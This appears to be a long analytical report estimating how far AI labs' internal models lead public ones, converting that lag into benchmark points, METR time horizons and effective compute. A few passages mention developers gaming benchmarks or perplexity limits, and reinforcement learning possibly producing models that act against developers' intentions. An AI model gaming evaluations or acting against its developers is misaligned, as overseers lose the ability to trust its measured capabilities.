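The best score has since risen to 173. Hong reported that Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were the top two models. Epoch's line, extended to mid-November, reaches 168, with a 90% interval from 164.5 to 174. The new record is about 5 points above the line but still just inside the range expected at the old rate. The refit that raised GPT-5.2's score may also explain some of the difference. A single high score is weak evidence that the rate has changed, so 14 points a year is a reasonable central figure. It may now be too low, though, because there are other signs of acceleration.

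### A test on open-weight models

Outsiders can check the conversion from months to points by comparing the best open-weight models with the best closed ones. Developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, publish the weights for anyone to download. Developers of closed models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, offer access only through their own services. Outsiders can test both kinds, so they can measure both the lag in months and the gap in points.

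Epoch AI compared the best open model with the closed frontier for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. The open model was four months behind on average, and 8 points lower, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points. The conversion appears to fail this test, because four months at 14 points a year is only 4.7 points, and a gap of 8 points would be nearly seven months of progress.

An earlier comparison had an even larger mismatch. For January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch AI found an average lag of three months and an average gap of about 7 points. The frontier rose by roughly 9 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-5 Pro, so a three-month lag should have produced a gap of only a little over 2 points.

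#### The rule for catching up

Most of the 2026 mismatch comes from how Epoch decides that an open model has caught up. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch randomly resamples its benchmark results many times and refits the index each time. An open model counts as level with a closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of the resamples. This rule is lenient, because an open model that is probably several points worse than a closed one can still count as level with it.

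Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, shows how much this can matter. It scored 151.6 in the data Epoch used in May and was still the best open model on 28 May. The first closed model to beat that score was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was released on 18 November 2025 and scored 153.5. By a strict comparison of scores, open models were therefore a little over six months behind on 28 May. If the lenient rule counts Kimi K2.6 as level with both Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 154.2, the lag falls to less than four months, because no closed model beat GPT-5.2 Pro until 5 February 2026.

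Epoch calculates the gap in points without this leniency, by subtracting one best estimate from the other. On 28 May the best closed model, GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 159.4, 7.8 points above Kimi K2.6. The strict lag converts to 7.3 points, close to the measured gap, while the lenient lag in the example converts to only 4.3.

The same thing happens over the whole period. Epoch calculated that requiring an open model to have the higher score would raise the average lag from four months to six. At 14 points a year, six months is 7 points, and the measured gap is 8.

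#### What explains the remaining point

Stepwise releases could account for the rest. Gemini 3 Pro scored almost 2 points higher at release than Kimi K2.6 later did. The conversion starts from a gap of zero on Gemini 3 Pro's release day, so it misses this difference. In the long run such errors tend to cancel, because the conversion also keeps adding points while the top score stays flat between releases. But in Epoch's five months the closed record changed only about four times and the open record about three, too few for the errors to cancel reliably.

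Faster recent progress is another possible cause of the mismatch, but the evidence for it depends on the version of the index. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, the frontier rose about 16.5 points a year in the September 2026 scores, but about 13 in the May scores, which Epoch used for the comparison. An above-trend rate therefore explains little of the mismatch Epoch measured.

The test supports the conversion for lags measured by a strict rule, with an error of about one point in eight. Estimates based on the dates when staff and customers got the same model meet that condition, since nobody has to judge whether two models are equally good. But outsiders have to make that judgment when they treat one company's public model as a match for another's internal model, or Fable 5 as a match for Mythos Preview. If they accept "roughly as good", they will understate the lag and therefore the gap in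 benchmark points.

Epoch acknowledges that leading closed labs do not always release their most capable models. Open models are therefore further behind the best models in existence than the 8-point gap indicates. Suppose the best open model is six months behind the public frontier, by the strict rule, and the public frontier is four months behind the internal one. The open model is then ten months behind the internal frontier, or nearly 12 points.

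### Timing each benchmark separately

A rival analysis of open and closed models doesn't use the index. It sets thresholds on 17 benchmarks, usually every 5 percentage points, and measures the time between the first closed model crossing each threshold and the first open model doing so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 crossed the same ones 4.3 months later, in January 2025. The S-curve doesn't distort these lags, because each comparison is between two models at the same point on the same curve.

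In these results, open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can read, and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. At 14 points a year, those lags equal 5 to 7 points on public benchmarks and 9 to 12 on private ones. Epoch's figure of 8 points falls between the two ranges, as one might expect from an index that uses both kinds of benchmark.

The most likely explanation is that open-weight developers train more heavily towards public benchmarks, or leave some test questions in their training data. Epoch AI also sees some evidence that they optimise for benchmarks more aggressively. If so, the private figure is closer to the real lag.

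The private figure could also be too high. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese open models through other companies' servers, where faults can lower the scores. OpenAI has had access to some of the questions in FrontierMath, one of the private mathematics benchmarks, which may have helped its closed models. And many benchmarks had results for only some of the relevant models, so the authors had to judge whether a missing model would have crossed a threshold sooner. They had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, make most of these judgements and overruled some of them.

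The choice of benchmarks therefore changed the measured lag by almost a factor of two. That is probably a smaller problem for internal models, because a company is likely to prepare its successive models for benchmarks in much the same way. A bigger problem is that models are better at some subjects than others. Lee gave Astra 170 on Epoch's mathematics scale and 164 on its software engineering scale, a difference equal to five months of progress. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 overall but 167 in software engineering. If Astra had been internal while Fable 5.1 was the best public model, and no company had anything better, the gap would have been 2 points on the general index and zero in software engineering.

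## Converting the lag into longer tasks

METR's time horizon expresses a model's ability in hours of human work, which most people find easier to grasp than a gap of five ECI points. On this scale, a four-month lag means the best internal model can handle tasks roughly twice as long as the best public model can. That factor of two is fairly reliable for software tasks that a program can score. The horizons themselves are much less certain, because most of METR's tasks became too easy for the best models in 2026.

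### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's main suite in early 2026 had 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They take a person anywhere from seconds to more than a working day. Each comes with written instructions and a program that marks the result.

METR measures a task's length by paying skilled professionals to do it as fast as they can, then taking the geometric mean of the successful times (for example, two hours if the times are one hour and four hours). *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR typically has about four human attempts per task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid timing, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate.

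The people METR hires start each task unfamiliar with the project. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that someone who already knew the project would probably be faster, so a "two-hour task" may take an experienced employee less than two hours.

METR then runs an AI model on every task six times. Success gets rarer as tasks get longer, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results, much like the curves behind the ECI but with task length in place of difficulty:

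log odds of success = a − b × log₂(task length)

The number *a* is higher for more capable models, and *b* sets how quickly the odds fall each time the task length doubles. At a 50% success rate the odds are 1 to 1 and their logarithm is zero, so the curve crosses 50% where log₂(task length) equals *a* ÷ *b*. The task length at that point is the model's 50% time horizon. METR also publishes an 80% horizon from the same curve.

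A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people. Models are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average, and a model's chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's first estimate. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

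### From a lag to a multiplier

Time horizons have grown by a roughly constant percentage, so the lag goes into an exponent:

internal horizon = public horizon × 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

For a lag of 122 days, or four months, the answer depends on which doubling time we use. METR's work offers several.

| Doubling time | Models and tasks behind it | Multiplier for a 122-day lag | A 10-hour public horizon becomes |
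|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | models from 2019 to 2025, original suite of 170 tasks | 1.5 | 15 hours |
| 131 days | models since 2023, suite of 228 tasks | 1.9 | 19 hours |
| about 110 days | November 2026 update, with longer tasks | 2.2 | 22 hours |
| 89 days | models since 2024, suite of 228 tasks | 2.6 | 26 hours |

The figures of 196, 131 and 89 days come from METR's announcement of the 228-task suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news article, gives the November figure as roughly 3.6 months.

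Some of the apparent speed-up comes from the choice of tasks. On the original suite, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The larger suite lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4, by 35% and 57%, and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. Lower estimates for older models and higher ones for newer models made the trend line steeper, and the doubling time fell to 131 days. METR thinks the new suite is better but says it probably measures a slightly different trend.

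A doubling time of 110 to 131 days seems best for late 2026. The 196-day figure depends partly on models as old as GPT-2. The 89-day figure covers a short period, and METR gives no confidence interval for it. METR's interval for the 131-day figure is 107 to 161 days, which gives a multiplier between 1.7 and 2.2.

If internal models improve in steps, these multipliers are somewhat too high, for the same reason as on the ECI. Half of an average ECI step equals about 29 days of progress. Subtracting 29 days from the lag lowers the multiplier from 1.9 to 1.6 with a 131-day doubling time, and from 2.2 to 1.8 with a 110-day doubling time.

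#### Errors that cancel

The multiplier is more reliable than either horizon. If METR's contractors were slow and every task should count as half as long, the public and internal horizons would both halve, and the multiplier between them would stay the same.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) supports this. It reanalyzes METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR treats as exact. A systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting the human attempts that failed would raise them by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

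One possible error would not cancel out. If METR gave its harder tasks to its better contractors, the long tasks would look shorter than they should, and the doubling time would be wrong too. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

Individual models can also be far from the trend. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had about 12. The horizon grew by a factor of 2.4, while the 131-day trend predicts a factor of 1.5 over that period. Either Opus 4.6 was an unusually large improvement or at least one of the measurements was inaccurate.

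### What a doubled horizon is worth

When a model's time horizon doubles, its success rate rises by much less than a factor of two. The change can be calculated from METR's figures for GPT-5. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, gives the model's 80% horizon as 25 minutes. Between that and its 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, task length doubles about 2.45 times and the odds of success fall from 4:1 to 1:1. Each doubling of task length therefore cuts the odds by about 43%.

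An internal model with twice GPT-5's horizon and a curve of the same slope would succeed 64% of the time on tasks of 2 hours 17 minutes, compared with GPT-5's 50%. On 25-minute tasks, it would succeed 88% of the time, compared with GPT-5's 80%. Staff would notice the improvement, but they would still have to check the model's work.

A model would need all 2.45 doublings to do the longer tasks 80% of the time. At 131 days each, those doublings take about ten and a half months, and a four-month lead is less than half of that.

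The multiplier should be about the same at 80% success as at 50%. METR finds very similar trends for the two horizons. Nguyen and Fithian found that the basic logistic method predicts results better when all models share one slope. With a shared slope, the ratio between two models' horizons is the same at every success rate. So if an internal model has a 50% horizon of 20 hours and the best public model has one of 10 hours, the internal model's 80% horizon should also be about twice the public model's, which might be only an hour or two.

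Stating the gap in hours causes a different confusion, because the number of hours grows even when the lag stays the same. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes, so a model four months ahead of it would have had a horizon of 7 or 8 minutes, less than 4 minutes longer. If the best public model has a 40-hour horizon, a model four months ahead of it would have a horizon about 36 hours longer. Someone who compared the two differences might conclude that companies had begun to hold back far more capability, even though the lag was four months in both cases.

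#### Equal multipliers, unequal steps

A doubling in task length also represents more progress at some lengths than at others. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and estimated from the data how difficulty changes with human time. They found that difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbed steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

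This matters little for the size of a step today, because the best models' horizons are well past 30 minutes, where the relationship is close to a straight line. But the models behind the 131-day trend began at about 4 minutes and passed through the whole flat stretch, where gains were easier, so their trend may overstate how quickly horizons grow at longer lengths. The November figure of about 110 days is some evidence against a slowdown, because METR had added much longer tasks by then.

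Very long horizons are hard to interpret. METR (2026) noted in January that its tasks are self-contained, while most human work that lasts months requires collaboration. It was unsure whether a three-year horizon would mean that a model could replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager or one who works entirely alone. The task suite can't distinguish between these cases because none of its tasks involves going back and forth with a human.

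In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, METR's Cotra (2026) raised a related problem, arguing that long projects are easier to divide than short tasks. A team can split a month-long software project into parts, whereas five people can't usefully split an hour of debugging. If most year-long projects are collections of tasks that take a few weeks, a model that can reliably do two-week tasks might work through projects of any length, with other models as managers. Doubling the length of task a model can do from 40 hours to 80 could then matter far more than doubling it from 2 hours to 4. Cotra expected this to work only partly, since dividing up a six-month project cleanly might take two months.

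### When models outgrow the tasks

To find where a model's curve crosses 50%, METR needs tasks that the model often fails, and by early 2026 it was running out of them. The 228-task suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five. The times for the other 26 are estimates, so errors in them could shift the top end of the scale substantially.

Opus 4.6 was already near the ceiling of the task suite in February. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks in the suite that were longer than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

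The top of that interval is more than 12 times the bottom, or over three and a half doublings. At 110 to 131 days per doubling, the interval covers 13 to 16 months of progress, while the lag we want to convert is perhaps four months. METR's interval for Opus 4.5, from just under 3 hours to just over 12, is narrower but still covers about nine months.

Testing an internal model on the same suite would therefore not have revealed the gap. A direct comparison would cancel some of the uncertainty, because METR's intervals include uncertainty from the choice of tasks, and both models would attempt the same ones. But the upper end of the estimate for Opus 4.6 is so uncertain because the model failed too few tasks, and a better model would fail even fewer.

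METR measured one model that the public could not use. On 8 May 2026, a month before Fable 5 came out, it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the result as at least 16 hours. The same day, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

Mythos's 16-hour horizon is at least a third longer than Opus 4.6's 12 hours. That ratio is a poor estimate of the gap in May, because the Mythos figure is only a minimum and METR had no horizon for two newer public models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. METR says an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks and that it may skip some releases. Outsiders who want to multiply the public horizon by two may therefore find that nobody has measured it for the newest public models.

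### METR's longer tasks

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published by METR in November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested public models on a harder set of tasks that require skills relevant to AI research. They concluded that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than anything in the old suite, and some are more open-ended.

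Faisal reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That fits the earlier trend well. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in early February, a 131-day doubling time predicts 37 hours by Astra's release in early September, and a 110-day one predicts 46, so a 40-hour week falls between the two. The agreement is partly luck, given how uncertain the 12 hours are, but it suggests that growth did not stall once models passed the old suite's limit. Growth was much faster than Cotra's January median forecast of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, Cotra's guess had risen to over 100 hours.

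With a four-month lag, a public time horizon of one working week implies an internal horizon of about two weeks. This estimate applies to tasks with checkable answers, and models did worse on tasks that require judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of them useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

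This is probably because reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results during training, works best when a program can check the result. It is harder to apply to decisions such as which research direction to pursue, where success may take months to show. A company's internal model could therefore handle software tasks twice as long as the best public model can, but have barely better research judgment.

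#### Horizons on real work

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark horizons greatly exaggerate what models can do in practice. Naam compared these horizons with OpenAI and Google data on how models perform on real work inside the companies. METR has no horizons for many recent models, so Naam used METR horizons estimated from the models' ECI scores. At 80% success, these estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found for the same model on its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's.

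Shorter horizons on real work would not by themselves damage the conversion. If both the public and the internal horizon were 33 times shorter, the internal model would still be ahead by a factor of two. A bigger problem is Naam's other finding, that OpenAI's horizon on real work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. With a longer doubling time, the same lag produces a smaller multiplier.

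It is unclear how much weight this comparison deserves, because it covers only four months and Naam relied on reconstructed METR horizons instead of measured ones. Impossible tasks, an objection Naam discusses, could also distort it. If a fifth of real requests fail because the instructions are wrong or the data is missing, no model can complete more than 80% of them, so 80% horizons will stay near zero however capable models become. Staff may also give a better model harder work, which would hide some of its improvement.

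But METR's own results are consistent with Naam's. In its original study, models did worse on messier tasks. In later work, their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. A multiplier of two is therefore best read as a claim about well-specified software tasks. The multiplier may be smaller for the messier work that makes up most jobs, but nobody has measured it well enough to say by how much.

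## Converting the lag into compute

Outsiders can also express a lag as how many times as much compute the public model's developer would have needed, with the same methods, to match the internal model. On current trends, a four-month lag corresponds to about three times as much compute. This is the least certain of the three conversions because it depends on figures that companies have almost stopped publishing.

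### Effective compute

Researchers count training computation in FLOP, short for floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. The largest training runs take more than 10^25 of them. A raw count leaves out much of the progress in AI, because developers keep finding better data, designs and training methods that get more out of each operation. Effective compute adjusts for this:

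effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is the factor by which the computation needed to reach a given capability has fallen since a base year. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP, and matching it with base-year methods would have taken 36 times as much. The model's effective compute is then 3.6 × 10^26 base-year FLOP.

The idea comes from forecasting. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on when human-level AI might arrive converted expected algorithmic progress into an equivalent increase in training compute. A later model by Davidson multiplied software efficiency by training compute, as in the formula above.

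Because effective compute is a product, its growth factors multiply. If training compute grows by a factor of *g* each year and efficiency by a factor of *h*, effective compute grows by *g* × *h*. For a lag in months:

internal effective compute ÷ public effective compute = (g × h)^(lag ÷ 12)

Four months is a third of a year, so a four-month lag is worth the cube root of the annual factor.

### Estimating the two growth rates

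The total compute used to train frontier language models has grown four- to fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI cautions that it has little data on closed models after early 2025.

Efficiency is harder to measure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combined frontier models' capability scores with estimates of their training compute, then used statistics to separate gains due to more compute from gains due to better software. It found that each year developers need about one-sixth as much compute as the year before to reach the same capability.

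Patel and Han (2026) got a much lower figure from an experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They took a published model design and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models with different combinations of the two. Over the period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If those gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9 times a year.

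Patel and Han tested public methods, and only for the initial stage of training (pretraining). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used the scores of finished models, which also reflect post-training and any methods the companies keep secret. The sixfold figure therefore better fits a gap between two companies' finished models, and 1.9 is a reasonable low estimate.

| Case | Training compute, growth per year | Efficiency, growth per year | Effective compute, growth per year | Value of a four-month lag |
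|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4× | 1.9× | 7.5× | 2.0× |
| Middle | 4.5× | 6× | 27× | 3.0× |
| High | 5× | 10× | 50× | 3.7× |

The tenfold efficiency gain in the last row is an assumption, included because AI may have sped up the search for better methods since the older data ended. One hint of this is in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which quotes someone at METR who thinks efficiency gains are a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

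The highest annual factor is almost seven times the lowest, but taking the cube root reduces that ratio to less than two. The half-step correction for stepwise progress lowers the middle value from 3.0 to 2.3.

#### What a factor of three means

Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates that ten times the effective compute improves a model by about one standard deviation on the scale of human test-takers. The estimate has wide error bars. It rests partly on the exam results of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4; GPT-4 scored roughly one standard deviation higher and had perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. By this estimate, tripling effective compute improves a model by about half a standard deviation, enough to take an average student to about the 68th percentile.

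Effective compute is not an independent check on the benchmark conversion, because the sixfold efficiency figure comes from capability scores. Converting four months into compute, and then compute into capability, mostly gives back the original trend.

The ratio is more useful for working out what a competitor would need to catch up. In the middle case, four months of extra training compute contributes a factor of 1.65, and four months of better methods contributes 1.8. A developer using the public model's methods would therefore need about three times the public model's training compute to match the internal model, while one that stole or rediscovered the newer methods would need 1.65 times.

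### Why the growth rates are uncertain

An efficiency gain can be larger or smaller in a big training run than in a small one. Suppose a new method cuts the computation needed by a factor of two in a run of 10^19 FLOP, the largest size Patel and Han tested, and that factor grows by 26% with every tenfold increase in size. In a run of 10^26 FLOP, the method would cut the computation by a factor of ten. Other improvements help small models but do little for large ones. Outsiders can't tell which kind is more common, because that would take full-size experiments that only a few companies can afford.

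Outsiders also know little about how large recent training runs are. In March 2025, Anthropic told Willison (2025) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and that future models would be much bigger. In December 2026, the company's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year still used less than 10^26 FLOP each, often far less. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that some of these models advanced the frontier.

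The two upper limits constrain the growth rate but don't determine it. At the industry trend of 4.5 times a year, a training run grows about 14-fold in the 21 months between Sonnet 3.7's release and November 2026. To grow that fast and stay below 10^26 FLOP, Anthropic would have had to start from less than about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. If Sonnet 3.7 used more than that, the company's typical run has grown more slowly than the trend. The gap in effective compute would be no smaller, because Anthropic's models kept improving at least as fast as before, but more of the improvement would have come from efficiency.

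Chip sales are an imperfect substitute for the scarce information about training runs, because they follow a different trend. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, while OpenAI's grew about fourfold. The five best-equipped AI developers together probably used less than half of the world total. A company's own total is also an imperfect guide, because the same chips serve customers and run experiments, so the total can quadruple while the largest training run grows much less. Over a lag of a few months, though, the error is small. If growth is 3 times a year instead of 4.5, a four-month lag corresponds to a factor of 2.6 instead of 3.0.

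### Perplexity as a bridge from compute to capability

Late in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published perplexity measurements that could partly fill this hole. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. A tester gives the model the first three words, looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The average over every token in a long text is the log-perplexity, also called the loss. A model that gave each correct token a 40% chance would have a loss of 0.92, and better models have lower losses.

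Loss is a natural measure for converting the lag into compute because it depends on computation in a fairly predictable way. In the standard formula, loss equals a fixed minimum, which reflects the unpredictability of the text, plus one term that shrinks as the model gets larger and another that shrinks as the training data grows. Developers can therefore estimate how much more computation would reduce loss before they use it. Loss also tends to fall as models get better at useful work.

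Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released the company's measurements on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and acknowledged that competitors can see from them where OpenAI stands. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce breakthroughs in mathematics. At these losses, the typical probability a model gives the correct token is 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70.

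#### Four months on the loss scale

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 OpenAI models on text from the company's own codebase. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

A four-month lag therefore corresponded to 0.007 at the old pace and 0.052 at the new one. For comparison, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were 0.08 apart. At the new pace, a model takes less than five months to go from 0.76, where the mathematical breakthroughs began, to the top of the range where Pachocki expects the next major change.

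Redwood Research's estimate that GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5 gives a rough way to convert drops in loss into compute. If every equal drop in loss takes the same multiple of compute, a drop of 0.052 corresponds to a factor of 4.5 to 9, and a drop of 0.007 to a factor of 1.2 to 1.4. The middle estimate of 3.0 from the long-run trends falls between these two ranges. The range of 4.5 to 9 may even be too low, since each further drop should take more compute as the loss approaches its floor.

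Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worried the sudden change of pace was an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, although OpenAI admits that its test text is small. Another possible explanation is that OpenAI switched tokenizers with GPT-4o. A tokenizer is the program that cuts text into tokens, and longer tokens give a model more to guess each time, which raises the loss even if the model is no worse. The switch might have hidden some progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but it would not explain the steep fall two years later.

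A more ordinary explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. In a LessWrong comment, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and applied two years of accumulated research and computing power within about six months. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, in similar terms. If gw is right, the rapid fall should end once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

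The reason OpenAI's loss fell quickly in 2026 matters a great deal for forecasts of 2027. It matters less for the gap in late 2026, because a four-month lag in December runs from August to December, entirely within the year of that fall. However, the data come from a single company and cover only the first stage of training.

#### The proposal to use perplexity as a limit

Besides transparency, Pachocki suggested that developers adopt common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. A week later, Brockman and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar but broader proposal. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes it as a series of agreed limits on superintelligence, with safeguards required before each step up.

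Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's figures and published Anthropic's own loss curve, which runs from Claude 1 to the company's latest internal models. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so outsiders can compare the shapes of the curves but not their heights. They therefore cannot use the curves to tell whether Anthropic's or OpenAI's best internal model is ahead.

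Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The most important for estimating a gap is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (凤凰网科技, 2026) gives Kaplan's capability scores for four OpenAI models on Anthropic's version of the ECI. A Chinese blog post, *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026), lists the models' losses as well.

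| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss, but o1 and o3 have higher capability scores. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. If a company had kept o3 internal while the public had GPT-4o, comparing their losses would have shown no gap, although their capability scores were 22 points apart. Anthropic's Sonnet models also gained about 10 points between versions 3.5 and 3.7 with almost no change in loss.

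The same problem affects the effective-compute formula, though less severely. The formula counts an operation in reinforcement learning as equal to one in pretraining, but at a given moment a company can gain much more capability from one than from the other. When the lag is only a few months, the internal model may be the public model with more reinforcement learning, so its capability has jumped while its training compute has hardly grown. The sixfold efficiency figure comes from finished models, so it includes such gains on average, but it doesn't measure how large they were in the past four months.

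The opposite mismatch appeared in 2026, when OpenAI's loss broke sharply from its old trend but the ECI did not. In a research note from 5 December, METR suggested that this may be because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, the text they write while working on a problem. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a format it reviews less thoroughly than its regular research. If the hypothesis is correct, a model that is better at predicting text is not necessarily proportionally better at carrying out tasks.

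Kaplan also objects that if loss became a limit, a company could adjust its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could be extremely capable. A limit would also give companies a reason to shift effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions.

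Larsen and colleagues think a perplexity limit would do more good than harm, but they point out that companies could keep discovering better training methods without using them, then improve their models very quickly if the limit ended. An outsider who compared models while the limit was in force would see only a small gap, because the companies would not yet have trained models with those methods.

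Outsiders should therefore treat loss as evidence about one part of progress. Publishing it already gives them a dated series of measurements that includes internal models, which they lacked before. The series would be more useful if companies tested their models on a shared text, which Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily make. Tying loss to a limit would make the published figures less trustworthy, because companies would then benefit from reporting high losses.

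### More computation for each task

A company can use more compute than the public both to train a model and to run it. With more compute, a model can reason for longer, make more attempts at a task, or divide the work among many copies of itself. Staff can therefore get better results than customers from the same model, even on the day of its release, when the lag may be zero.

Repeated attempts help most when a program can check the answers. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is:

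1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one success in 10 attempts and a 99% chance in 100. Repeated attempts suit work such as mathematical proofs, where software can pick out the correct answer. They help much less with an essay or a business plan, because someone still has to find the good one among the attempts.

In practice attempts are not independent, so the formula is too optimistic. For example, GPT-5 failed every attempt on about a third of the tasks near its time horizon. More attempts of the same kind would probably help little on those tasks, which may need longer reasoning or a better model.

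Longer reasoning tends to have diminishing returns. Over a wide range, each doubling of tokens adds roughly the same amount to a model's score, until the score levels off. Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling adds one ECI point, though the real figure depends on the model and the task. Staff who use ten times as many tokens as customers, which is about 3.3 doublings, would then get results about 3.3 points better with the same model. At 14 points a year, that equals almost three months of progress.

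#### How much more the companies spend

*AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter piece, compares a research run at Anthropic with the most generous consumer subscription. The run used 31 million tokens in about 36 hours. A subscriber who pays $200 a month and uses the plan to its limit gets about 3 million tokens of a top model in the same time, and a typical subscriber uses far fewer. At November 2026 prices for the best public models, the run's tokens would have cost about $1,250 and the subscriber's about $125. The run used an unreleased model, so its real cost is unknown.

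A roughly tenfold difference also occurs in ordinary work. Parekh puts the limit of the $200 plan at about $2,500 of use a month, or $83 a day. By the time of Astra's launch, OpenAI's median researcher was using about seven times that, $600 a day. The difference is much larger for the biggest internal projects, such as OpenAI's run of roughly ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes problem.

A business can also pay by the token instead of subscribing, and 31 million tokens cost as much as a laptop. At that scale, money is the main difference between lab staff and the public. Access becomes the main difference when a project needs thousands of agents at once, because labs limit how quickly customers can use their models and have priority on their own chips.

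This source of hidden capability is also easier to investigate than an unreleased model. Without inside knowledge of the company's work, outsiders can run a public model on the same tasks with one, ten and a hundred times the usual budget, measure how much its results improve, and estimate what staff would get from it.

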